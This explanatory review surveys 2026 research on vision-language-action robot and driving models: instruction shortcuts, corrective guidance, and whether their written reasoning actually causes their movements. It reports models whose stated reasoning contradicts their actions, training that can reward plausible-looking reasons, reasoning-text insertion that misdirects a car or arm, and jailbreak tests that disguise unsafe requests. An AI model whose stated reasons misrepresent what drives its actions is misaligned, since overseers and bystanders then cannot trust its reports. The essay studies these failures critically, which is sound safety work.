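A robot that reaches for the wrong object may have failed to find the right one, or it may have found the right one and still reached for another. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a series of tests designed to distinguish these cases.

They first looked at where the arm went when they asked for a different object in a familiar scene. Three of the six VLAs, including SmolVLA, moved the arm to where that scene's original task would have taken it. This is the scene shortcut, in which the movement depends on the picture and barely on the new request. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 moved the arm to where the requested object had stood in training, even though the object was now somewhere else. This is the instruction shortcut. Whether a robot "ignores language" therefore depends on which model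 controls it.

Zhang and colleagues then measured attention, which is how strongly one part of the network's input draws on another. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention linking the bottle's name to its new position in the image rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention did not shift to the new position. π0.5 had apparently matched the name to the right place in the image, but its arm usually went to the old place.

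Attention to information doesn't prove that the network used it, so the researchers blocked connections to test whether it did. In π0.5, an instruction can affect the movement by two routes. On the grounding route, the part of the network that processes the image uses the instruction to pick out the named object, and the result then passes to the action component. On the direct route, the instruction goes straight to the action component.

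The test covered 200 trials in which the target had swapped places with another object. The robot reached the moved target in 29 trials with both routes open, in none with the grounding route blocked, and in 64 with the direct route blocked. Blocking the direct route also cut the number of times it went to the old place by about half.

Blocking the grounding route eliminated all 29 correct reaches, so the network had been using grounding to locate the target in those cases. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of correct reaches, so that route had been interfering. The same instruction was driving the arm towards both the target and the old place, and the shortcut to the old place usually overrode the grounding.

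This conflict disappears when everything is where it was in training, because both routes then lead to the same place. With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes. A developer who tested only those scenes would see no sign of the shortcut.

The explanation is still incomplete, because the robot failed to reach the moved target in 136 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked. The finding is also specific to π0.5, since π0 never reached the moved target with either route blocked. The test used only five simulated tasks, although the researchers counted conservatively. They excluded reaches to places the robot might have known from another task. Including them would have raised the starting figure from 29 to 42.

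### Correcting the movement without new training

Zhang and colleagues used this result to build a correction, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), that strengthens one route and suppresses the other. It works on the velocity $v$ that π0.5 predicts at each step as it turns noise into a movement by flow matching. The computer repeats the prediction with each route blocked. The change from blocking grounding gives the grounding effect $v_g$, and the change from blocking the direct route gives the direct effect $v_d$. The corrected velocity is

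$$\tilde v = v + 5v_g - v_d$$

Suppose positive velocities point towards the moved object and negative ones towards its old place. The normal prediction is −0.2, so the arm is heading for the old place. Blocking grounding changes the prediction to −0.3, so grounding contributed $v_g = -0.2 - (-0.3) = 0.1$. Blocking the direct route instead changes it to +0.1, so the direct effect is $v_d = -0.2 - 0.1 = -0.3$. The corrected velocity is −0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the arm turns towards the object.

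Making the instruction stronger can have the opposite effect. If the prediction without an instruction were 0, the whole instruction would contribute −0.2, and doubling that would send the arm to the old place even faster. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect with an earlier method that amplifies the whole instruction, which reduced correct reaches for a moved can of soup from 21 out of 50 to 5.

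PSG's largest gain was on LIBERO's Object tasks with moved targets, where it raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Over three groups of tasks, the average rose from 31.7% to 44.7%, while success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The improvement varied by object. The normal policy never reached the moved milk in 50 attempts, while the corrected one reached it 46 times. PSG did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name the network had not reliably linked to the object.

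PSG adds no demonstrations and provides no object positions, so π0.5 must already have had the skills it needed for these extra successes. This complicates the claim that robots mainly lack perception and control. In many of these trials, the robot could locate the object and pick it up, but it did not use the object's location to guide its movement.

### Is the training data to blame?

Defenders of VLAs can reply that the experiments show these policies had poor demonstrations, and are little evidence of what a VLA could learn from better ones. If the bowl is always in the same place, "go to the bowl" and "go to that place" predict the demonstrator's movements equally well, so training doesn't penalise the wrong rule.

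Chen and colleagues tested this with Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), which adds demonstrations where the same instruction requires a different movement because the scene is different. It also trains the network on each demonstration together with its counterpart. They used a real UR5e arm to put objects such as a Coke can into a box. They trained every policy on 400 demonstrations, all in one layout for the standard policy and 100 in each of four layouts for the ECT policies.

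The standard policy succeeded in all 40 trials with the objects in their original layout, but in only 3 of 40 with the objects in positions that no policy had trained on. Varied demonstrations alone raised this to 30, and training on the matched pairs raised it to 35. If a robot had to succeed both before and after a change in layout, the standard policy could pass at most 3 of 40 pairs of trials.

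Collecting more data does not by itself have this effect. In simulation, Chen and colleagues trained policies on a quarter, half and all of the original demonstrations. In every group of tasks, the success rate after a counterfactual change stayed at least 34 percentage points below the rate on the original tasks.

The camera images in the new demonstrations must also differ enough to show which action is right. In one early attempt, the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the images too similar. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

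ECT helped less in simulation, where average success rose from 36% to 59% after objects swapped places and from 21% to 28% when the target or goal changed. Its limits matched gaps in the training data. In one group of tasks, when the researchers named a new destination, the standard policy still put the object in the original place in 29 of 30 trials, while the ECT policy did so in 3. When they named a different object, both policies still picked up the bowl, because every training instruction in that group had named the same bowl.

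Data is therefore a large part of the problem, but this doesn't fully answer the sceptics. The ECT policy on the real arm could usually handle new positions, while the simulated one could not handle new object names. Finding a can in a new position also mostly requires grounding, without a conclusion like "the fridge has broken down, so the milk should go in the cool box".

The data can't be the whole cause either, because different networks learn different shortcuts from the same demonstrations. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) trained several VLAs on two tasks, each recorded from its own camera angle, then swapped the angles to test whether the robot followed the instruction or the view. SmolVLA never followed the misleading view, although it is much smaller than π0 and π0.5. Replacing its VLM generally made it more likely to do so. With Qwen2.5-VL,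 the VLM that scored best on general tests, the robot often followed the view.

But SmolVLA was also one of the three models that followed the scene instead of the request in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A model that ignores one misleading cue can still follow another, so passing a test with one such cue is weak evidence of how the model will handle others.

### Can robots combine skills in new ways?

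A robot that only repeats familiar movements should also struggle to combine known steps in a new order. Zhou and colleagues found that a policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a more controlled version, set at a fast-food counter. In training, the robot packed a burger and then either fries or a drink. In the test, it had to pack fries and then a drink. It had practiced both steps, but it tended to reach for the burger because every training sequence had started with one.

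In another trial, the robot began with only one burger left on the tray. During training, a single remaining burger had meant that it was time to pack the fries, so the robot skipped the first step. A robot that kept track of what it had packed would not make this mistake, so memory of earlier steps might help here even without better reasoning.

The best evidence that robots can combine skills in new ways comes from developers. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* announced "the first signs of compositional generalization" in its latest VLA. The company says π0.7 can use unfamiliar kitchen appliances and can fold laundry with a robot for which it had no folding data. In the technical paper, Ai, Amin and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt about as well as expert operators did when they first tried to steer that robot. They also write that earlier VLAs often struggled to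 follow even instructions from their own training unless developers trained them further on the task.

Physical Intelligence's method fits the view that training data matters a lot. Besides a short instruction, each recording came with detailed descriptions of the steps, ratings of how well the robot had done and pictures of what the scene should look like next. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company considers this training recipe more important than the network's design.

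In one of the demonstrations, a robot loads a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to the website Live in the Future, the training data contained only two air-fryer recordings, neither of which involved cooking. If that count is right, the robot can't have copied the whole task, although it could have borrowed movements from similar tasks, such as opening drawers.

It's less clear who worked out the steps. Ai and colleagues explain that a person can coach π0.7 through a new task with spoken instructions, one step at a time, and then use the record of that coaching to train a planning model that lets the robot do the task on its own. The person therefore supplies the plan during coaching, and the trained planner has already seen that task broken into steps. Carrying out those steps with an unfamiliar appliance shows impressive grounding and control, and perhaps a real combination of skills,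 but it doesn't show that the robot worked out the plan.

### Which robots do these results cover?

Most of the failures come from small, open models that were further trained on a few simulated tasks. π0.5 dates from April 2025, and Physical Intelligence has since released two newer generations. Narrow training on 50 demonstrations per task could well teach shortcuts that a model with broader training would avoid. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the base versions of π0 and π0-FAST no longer linked names to moved objects even before being trained on LIBERO, so that final training can't explain all of the failures.

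ECT's real-robot result comes from one arm and one kind of task. Chen and colleagues did not test walking robots, navigation or tasks that depend on careful control of contact. Their best corrected policies still did worse on counterfactual tasks than on familiar ones in every group of simulated tasks.

None of these experiments tested a closed commercial model such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, and Physical Intelligence ran its own tests of π0.7. Low scores for π0.5 are therefore weak evidence about the newest commercial robots, but a company's own demonstrations are a poor substitute for independent trials with counterfactual changes. Such trials may become easier to run because, in October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets outside developers train its latest models on their own data and use them on their own robots.

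## Does a robot's stated reasoning show why it acted?

Suppose a driverless car writes "a cyclist has fallen ahead, so I will slow down" and then brakes. The sentence may have led to the braking, or the network may have gone straight from the camera image to braking and also produced a sentence that fits. A passenger would see the same words and movement either way, so it takes an experiment to tell which happened. Much of the evidence comes from driving models, because their stated reasons are short and their manoeuvres are easy to measure.

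### Agreement is not causation

Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, and comparing a robot's words with its movements doesn't show whether it is faithful. *Do What You Say*, a 2025 paper on checking robots' plans, defines a "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome. This gap matters to anyone near the robot, but it can occur even when the plan guided the robot's action. For example, a robot might write "pick up the glass", try to do so because of that sentence, and drop the glass. The opposite case is harder to detect, because the words and movement can match perfectly even when the words had no effect.

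A stricter definition asks what happens when someone changes the words. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, divide a driving model's text into steps $z_1$ to $z_K$, which lead from a description of the scene to a named manoeuvre. Let $o$ be what the car's sensors report and $a$ the path it plans. The text is faithful in the strict sense if, for every step $k$ and every replacement text $w$,

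$$P(a \mid o, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}, \mathrm{do}(z_k = w)) = \sum_{z_{k+1}, \dots, z_K} P(z_{k+1}, \dots, z_K \mid w)\, P(a \mid z_K)$$

The symbol $\mathrm{do}$ means that an experimenter overwrites the step. The sum on the right covers every way the model could write the steps after the overwritten one, and in each case the path depends only on the last step. The sensor reading $o$ does not appear in the sum. If the model wrote "keep lane" and the experimenter changes it to "turn right", the path must turn right, even though the camera image still suggests keeping to the lane. If only 30 paths in 100 turned right, the text would have some influence on the path, but the image would also be affecting it without going through the text.

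Probably no useful driving model fully meets this definition. The words "turn right" don't specify the radius of the bend, so the model has to take some of the information for the path directly from the image. Strict faithfulness may also be undesirable. If the text says to turn right into a wall, a car that doesn't follow it is less faithful but safer than one that does. A more practical definition would require the type of manoeuvre to follow the text and let the image determine the details.

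Overwriting text takes a controlled experiment for every claim. It is easier to check only that the description matches the image, the reason follows from the description, and the path carries out the reason. Strictly faithful text passes all three checks, so a failure is evidence against strict faithfulness, but passing proves much less. Suppose the image shows a cyclist, the network forms an internal signal for "brake" as soon as it processes the image, and both the text and the path depend on that signal. The text will mention the cyclist, the path will have the robot slow down, and every check will succeed. Yet overwriting the text would not change the path, because the path never depended on the text.

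### Words that match and words that steer

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three driving VLAs at Uber. They measured how well each model's stated reasoning agreed with its actions, then replaced the reasoning text. The models were ORION and two versions of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA model that writes a short reason and then plans a path.

ORION initially looked the most trustworthy because its stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down matched its planned movement in 74–100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. Agreement was sometimes far lower for Alpamayo 1.5, at 13% when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane. This was partly because Alpamayo braked early and kept writing that it should slow down when it was already moving very slowly.

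The researchers then took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. The distance ORION planned to travel over the next three seconds became shorter in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, at 81.4% of steps and 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect, at 0.85 metres. An instruction to accelerate made the car brake more. The text therefore affected ORION's action component, but not through its meaning.

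Alpamayo 1.5 changed its plan in the direction the inserted text implied. On the same empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel over two seconds by 0.35 metres, text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and text telling it to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing, so the act of inserting text did not cause these changes. In a simulated drive with the false text about a car, the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds.

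On another route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four attempts while its text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. With the acceleration text inserted, it finished every time, so the false text seems to have caused the stopping. Text that faithfully shows why a robot acted can therefore reveal a mistake without preventing it.

These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator whose images differ from Alpamayo's training data, which may have made the model rely less on its cameras and more on its text. They also found that the text has less effect when an object is clearly visible. The effects were three to five times weaker in the older Alpamayo R1. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning that rewarded version 1.5 for matching its actions to its words, although version 1.5 also has a stronger VLM and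 more training data.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar influence in simulated scenes built from real driving data. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, they used another model to correct Alpamayo 1.5's text as it wrote. In 300 difficult scenes, chosen because the uncorrected model had strayed far from the recorded path, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Choosing scenes this way may make any second attempt look better. Over all 888 scenes, the rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

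### What a person found in 200 driving scenes

Foutter and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, tested whether the reinforcement learning that makes Alpamayo's paths more accurate also improves its reasoning. They compared the model before and after this training on 200 scenes. For each scene, a person read both versions' reasoning beside the camera image and judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version planned a path closer to the human driver's.

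If better reasoning caused the better paths, the gains should appear mainly where the text had improved. Gains in sideways position were most reliable there, but the later model also tended to do better when both texts were equally wrong about the scene, and even when the person preferred the earlier text. For speed and distance along the road, whether the reasoning fitted the scene made little difference as long as the two texts were similar.

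The comparison shows that a more accurate path is poor evidence of better reasoning. It can't show that Alpamayo's text is unfaithful, because nobody overwrote the text and some of the six categories contain few of the 200 scenes. In a related result, *CausalDriveBench*, a 2026 test of causal reasoning in driving models, found that models fine-tuned for driving scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about cause and effect than the general VLMs they came from. The size of the loss depended on what the training rewarded.

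### Five checks and a critic

Foutter and colleagues then trained their own driving model to write text that holds together. Its text has a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, such as "yield" combined with "lane keeping". They check five links between the image, these three parts and the path. A text counts as consistent overall only if all five links hold:

$$F = R_1 R_2 R_3 R_4 R_5$$

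Each $R$ is 1 if the link holds and 0 if it doesn't, so one broken link makes the whole product 0.

The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model from Google, to judge the texts because there were tens of thousands, too many for people to judge. Four people also labelled 100 of the texts, and Gemini agreed with their majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. It was least reliable in judging whether the justification followed from the scene, where it agreed with individual people less than they agreed with one another.

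Gemini labelled 40,000 examples, some of which contained errors that the researchers had planted, for instance by swapping parts between texts. The researchers used the labels to train a smaller model, a critic called Pinocchio, to estimate whether each link holds. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases, was 87% for whole texts. This was lower for the two links that involve describing and interpreting the scene, at 81% and 78%.

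All versions of the driving model started from the same imitation training. One then received further training with a reward for path accuracy, and another with that reward plus one from the critic. The training scenes came from the United States, and the main test used about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Link | Imitation only | Rewarded for path accuracy | Path accuracy and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
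| Image to scene description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Scene description to justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Justification to named manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Named manoeuvre to path | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification to path | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

The stated manoeuvre almost always followed from the justification, even after imitation training alone. Both are text, and language models are good at making one sentence follow from another. The justification matched the image less reliably, and so did the manoeuvre and the path. Someone who judged the model by reading its explanations would mostly see how well the justification supported the manoeuvre.

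The version trained with the critic was more consistent than the version rewarded only for accuracy, but its path error was about 4% larger. Nearly four in ten of its texts still failed at least one check. Another version was rewarded when an AI judge found its reasoning similar to an expert's. It reached 57.5% consistency and described scenes better than the critic's version did, which suggests that much of the critic's advantage came from matching the path to the text. Rewarding text that helped to predict the right path left consistency at 25.0%, slightly below the level reached by imitation training.

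Gemini supplied the labels that trained the critic and also graded the final results. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning to match Gemini's judgments, including its mistakes. This is one way training can reward reasons that merely look good. The researchers also point out that even a perfect score would establish only consistency, not faithfulness.

### Sixty-six altered scenes

A rare hazard is a better test because the usual manoeuvre is wrong. The researchers used Gemini to add a hazard to each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Both the reasoning and the path should change in response to this counterfactual edit. They then used Gemini to judge whether the text responded properly, whether the path did, and whether the driving model both recognised the hazard and gave it as the reason for its response.

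The researchers report percentages. The approximate numbers of scenes in brackets follow by arithmetic, and Alpamayo's percentages fit 65 scenes better than 66.

| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Both, with the right link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% (11) | 15.4% (10) | 4.6% (3) |
| Rewarded for path accuracy | 16.7% (11) | 24.2% (16) | 4.5% (3) |
| Rewarded for expert-like reasoning | 9.1% (6) | 21.2% (14) | 4.5% (3) |
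| Path accuracy and critic | 18.2% (12) | 31.8% (21) | 7.6% (5) |

Foutter and colleagues describe the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the difference is five scenes against three. If both models had a true success rate of 6% and their results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least two scenes more than half the time. The result is therefore very weak evidence that training for consistency helps a car respond to hazards for the right reason. The difference in paths, 21 scenes against 10, is more convincing, but it doesn't show why the models chose those paths. Alpamayo was also trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the critic.

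The stated reasoning often didn't match the planned path. The critic's version planned a suitable path in about 21 scenes, but in 16 of those it failed the joint test because it gave no adequate reason. In other cases, the stated reasoning was suitable but the path was not. When a cyclist fell into the road, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down. The version rewarded for path accuracy wrote that it needed to slow down but planned to speed up.

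The low scores may exaggerate how badly these models would do on a real road. None of them had trained on AI-generated images, and a generated fire may not look like anything a camera records. Gemini was again the judge, and it had also added the hazards to the images. The test was also open-loop, meaning the model planned a path from recorded images but no car followed it. It therefore can't show whether a car that fails to brake in its first plan would brake half a second later, when the cyclist fills more of the image, or whether a small error would grow.

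### Rewriting the reasons of a robot arm

Experiments with one robot-arm model, DeepThinkVLA, have produced results that look contradictory. Before each group of ten arm movements, the model writes a short text that names the objects and the next step.

Karnik and colleagues found that the text a robot generated had little to do with what its gripper did. In simulated household tasks, 81% of the texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. In those cases, the fingers then moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and moved by no more than 2 millimetres the remaining 76.1% of the time. Some of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since the robot could generate "grasp the cup" while its arm is still approaching the cup, but the movements in the wrong direction are harder to explain.

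The researchers also replaced the text in 100 trials. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own text and 89% with a corrected version. It succeeded 91% of the time when words in the text were reversed, such as "grasp" changed to "release", 91% with no text, and 90% with gibberish. None of these differences is statistically reliable. The edits did change some gripper commands, but not in the direction the words indicated.

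Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a large effect when they made the reasoning text conflict with the instruction. They used LIBERO's ten Goal tasks, which share one scene, so only language sets the goal. They swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 trials for each combination.

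| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Robot's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot received the same wrong instruction, and only the reasoning differed. Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with improvement on all ten tasks. The reasoning text must therefore have influenced the movement, because the action component had no other input that specified the right goal.

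Before the trial, the researchers predicted that correct reasoning would bring the robot to within 5 to 15 points of normal performance, but it remained 38 points short. So the instruction probably still affected the robot's movement directly, although the conflict between the instruction and the reasoning, or the way the researchers inserted the reasoning, may also have reduced its performance.

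The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In Trinh's tests with a correct instruction, swapping the objects in the reasoning text lowered performance by about 19 points in the group of LIBERO tasks where language alone set the goal, but by only 3 to 6 points in the other three groups. If Karnik's 100 trials covered all four groups, the average loss would be about 8 points, close to the smallest loss so few trials could detect. The kind of edit probably matters as well. According to Karnik and colleagues, the earlier findings of Trinh's team show that the action component is sensitive to object names but not to the order of steps or to spatial words.

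DeepThinkVLA's text seems to work like a second instruction. Naming the stove helps send the arm there, while a sentence about whether the gripper is holding something has no reliable effect. The text can therefore be faithful about the robot's target object but not about the rest. The earlier experiment, in which a person's remark changed a WidowX robot's reasoning and made it succeed more often, also fits this reading, since a correction can work even if some sentences don't affect what the robot does.

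Other robot arms may follow their written reasoning more closely. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment that gave a policy called GraspVLA the instruction for one task and the reasoning for another. The policy completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the task in the instruction. An operator could therefore correct such a robot by editing its reasoning, but anyone else able to edit the text could misdirect it.

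### Cutting the reasoning short

Overwriting text requires a sensible replacement. A cheaper method is to stop the robot partway through its reasoning and ask for the movement immediately. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, call their version action faithfulness. If $A$ is the movement after the full text and $A_i$ the movement after only the first $i$ steps, the score is

$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

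The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two movements. If the full reasoning leads to a movement of 3 centimetres forward and 1 centimetre down, and the shortened reasoning leads to 2 centimetres forward and none down, the score is 1 + 1 = 2. A higher score means that the movement depended more on the missing text.

The method tests whether the robot's actions depend on the text, but not whether the text's meaning matters. ORION could score well because even the word "depicts" shifts its path. A low score is also ambiguous. If the picture and the text point to the same cup, removing the text may change nothing, even though the robot would have used the text in a harder case.

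Duan and colleagues applied the measure to the technique that Zawalski and colleagues had tested on the WidowX arm. When they removed all the reasoning, the score was notably low, meaning the robot moved in much the same way without it. They suggest this is because the robot's policy was developed from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without writing anything.

*Fast ECoT* mainly aims to reduce the time a robot takes per movement. Between one movement and the next, 91.6% of the plan's wording stays the same, so the robot can reuse the old plan instead of writing it again. It also produces the parts of the text and the movement at the same time, each based on the text from the previous moment. In simulation, this cut the time per movement from about 5.0 seconds to 2.2. In a further version, the movement doesn't wait for the new text, and the time fell to 0.7 seconds.

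Reusing old thoughts mostly preserved the faithfulness scores. The scores fell slightly when the researchers left out the list of visible objects, which changes often. The version that doesn't wait generally scored lower, probably because the text and the movement were further apart in time.

Because the robot produces its newest text and its movement at the same time, only text from a moment earlier could have influenced that movement. If a cup has just slid across the table, the text on the screen may correctly describe its new position while the arm acts on the old one. An accurate record of why the robot moved would have to include the text that the action component received.

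### Reasoning that leaves nothing to read

Some robot models do their intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers and never turn it into words. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that language is poorly suited to movement. A sentence like "put the cups away first" covers many groups of movements and gives little detail about the next one. Words also describe shapes, angles and forces badly. Their model produces up to two internal "thoughts", each compressed into 128 numbers, and uses them to generate the next 16 movements.

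The researchers call the thoughts "verifiable" because, in training, a slowly updated copy of the model also has to predict the right movements from these numbers. This shows that another network can use the numbers, but a safety inspector would take "verifiable" to mean that a person can find out what they represent and whether they are true.

People can see the numbers only indirectly. The researchers compressed them into simple plots and watched how the plots changed as the robot worked. In one trial, someone threw a pair of green socks from the robot's left to its right while it was reaching for them. The plotted line first followed the pattern for socks on the left, then moved towards the pattern for socks on the right. When people threw in other objects, including green fruit, the line stayed near one place until the green socks appeared.

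These plots suggest that the thoughts track the robot's target, and removing the thoughts made the model worse at handling moved objects and changed tasks. So the reasoning probably affects the movement, which no one can say of ORION's sentences. But the researchers could read the plots only because they already knew where the socks were. With an unfamiliar failure, an observer might see the line jump without learning whether the robot had mistaken a sleeve for a sock or planned to drop the basket.

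Robots that do write out their reasoning have the same problem. The text captures only part of what happens in the network, and the internal state that passes to the action component may contain information the text leaves out. Researchers can still experiment on that state, as they did by swapping π0.5's stored images and instructions. But they have to know which situation the swapped numbers came from, whereas anyone can read "turn right" and check whether the car turns right.

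## How much can safety assurance rest on what a robot says?

Because engineers can read and test a robot's written reasoning, a manufacturer might want to use it in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The maker of a kitchen robot could argue that the robot refuses dangerous requests, that software checks the robot's plan before the arm moves, and that investigators can read the robot's written reasoning after an accident.

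These arguments depend on different properties of the text. Faithfulness matters whenever someone uses the text to infer what caused a movement. The text may also have to be complete, meaning it mentions whatever makes the action dangerous, and timely, meaning it appears while someone can still use it. A sentence such as "I am putting the pan on the stove" can be faithful and timely but incomplete if it leaves out a child standing next to the stove.

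### Refusing a dangerous request

Safety assurance depends least on a robot's stated reasons when the robot refuses a request. A robot that refuses a harmful request and stays still does no harm, even if it gives a bad reason for refusing. To rely on refusal, the safety case must show that the robot recognises nearly all the dangerous requests it is likely to get, and that its refusal comes before the movement and prevents it.

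Google DeepMind measures the recognition part with the ASIMOV tests. The first set, from March 2025, used real images and hospital injury reports to create undesirable situations. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues introduced a second version, which tests whether models understand everyday facts about physical safety, for example that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic for models that direct other software. According to The Next Web, it tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands and reports when a task is impossible.

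The newest set, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's rules, and this set disguises unsafe requests as routine ones. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model from July. UA.News, citing Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5% for the two models and says the set contains 1,500 prompts.

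The two pairs of figures can't both be the overall result of one test. They may come from different parts of the test set or different ways of scoring, but the press accounts don't explain the difference. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that DeepMind did not identify the 99.5% as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. It would be unwise to use either pair in a safety case without the test records. The figures come from DeepMind itself, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified them.

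Both pairs show a large improvement. If all 1,500 prompts counted equally, ER 2 would have failed on about 270 or 398 of them, and Argon on about 8 or 18. The difference between 8 and 18 matters if someone keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent chance of success equal to the failure rate, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 39% at the lower rate and 70% at the higher one. These are rough illustrations, because a person learns from each refusal and real attempts therefore aren't independent. The prompt set is open source, so outsiders can repeat the test, but developers can also train on the prompts, and later scores may then overstate how good the models are.

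It is also unclear which robot the Argon score applies to. Infobae calls Argon the model that supervises the robot's decisions, while EconoTimes reports that DeepMind described it as a simulation engine that helped develop version 2.5. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, a Gemini Robotics ER model followed the workflow. A safety case for the humanoid in that trial would need the score of the model that was running.

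### Harmless requests and harmful movements

A refusal test scores what a robot says, but a robot that refuses in words may still move, depending on how engineers have connected its parts. When a separate planner such as ER 2 has to call the action model before anything moves, a refusal means that no call goes out, and engineers can check that link with ordinary software tests. When a VLA produces text and movement from one network, it would be rash to assume that a written "no" will stop the arm, because some VLAs made their usual movement even when the instruction was gibberish.

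Many accidents would also begin with a request that no robot should refuse, such as a request for a cup of tea. The robot may misjudge the handle, or fail to see a toddler behind the table, and spill the tea on the child, even if it can answer every question about hot drinks and children correctly.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a household robot receives 10,000 requests, 10 of which are disguised dangerous ones, and makes a dangerous movement in one of every 1,000 ordinary requests. If it resists 82% of the disguised requests, we would expect 1.8 dangerous actions from those and about 10 from the ordinary ones. Raising resistance to 99.5% cuts the first number to 0.05 but doesn't change the second. The total falls from 11.8 to 10.0, so a 36-fold reduction in dangerous actions from disguised requests removes only about 15% of all dangerous actions.

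Poor perception can keep a robot from refusing an unsafe task. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, citing the British newspaper Metro, describes tests by a group called Robocurve in which robots exceeded the accepted risk threshold 27% of the time. When the researchers blurred the camera images, the figure rose to 88%. The article doesn't name the robots or define the threshold, so the exact numbers are weak evidence. An increase is plausible, though, because a model can't object to a hazard it hasn't seen.

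Hansen and Xu call ER 2 Google's safest robotics model and report gains on tests of following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that even its models' feature for stopping when someone comes close is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Given that warning, a manufacturer has little basis for treating the model's judgement as a guarantee.

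### Choosing the movement that fits the plan

Software can also compare a robot's plan with what its arm is about to do. *Do What You Say* describes the most developed version. Researchers at NVIDIA and three universities trained π0 to write down all the steps of a task, which ones it had finished and which to do next. On familiar tasks, the model with the smallest training set always wrote correct plans. Most failures came from the movements, for example when the robot wrote that it would pick up the soup and then grasped the cream cheese.

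Their method, SEAL, leaves the trained policy unchanged and uses the randomness in its movements. After the robot writes a new plan, SEAL samples ten action sequences from the policy. A simulator runs each one to the point where the policy would stop to write again. SEAL then gives GPT-4o, a general VLM from OpenAI, the picture from the start of the task, the predicted final picture and the plan, and asks whether the outcome fulfils the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that gets a yes.

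SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on familiar tasks, and the researchers attributed an 8% gain to checking. They then tested new combinations of known steps. A policy that had learned to put items A and B in a basket, and separately item C, had to put in A and C. Policies without written plans succeeded in about 15% of trials on these tasks, regardless of how much training data they had. Written plans improved success a lot, and checking improved it further. Increasing the number of candidates from one to ten raised SEAL's success by 15%.

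When the researchers reworded the instructions or described the objects differently, SEAL still succeeded more than 91% of the time. With a new camera angle and background, it beat the next-best method by over 17% but succeeded only 45% of the time. A checker can only choose among the movements it is given, so it can't pick a good one if all ten are bad.

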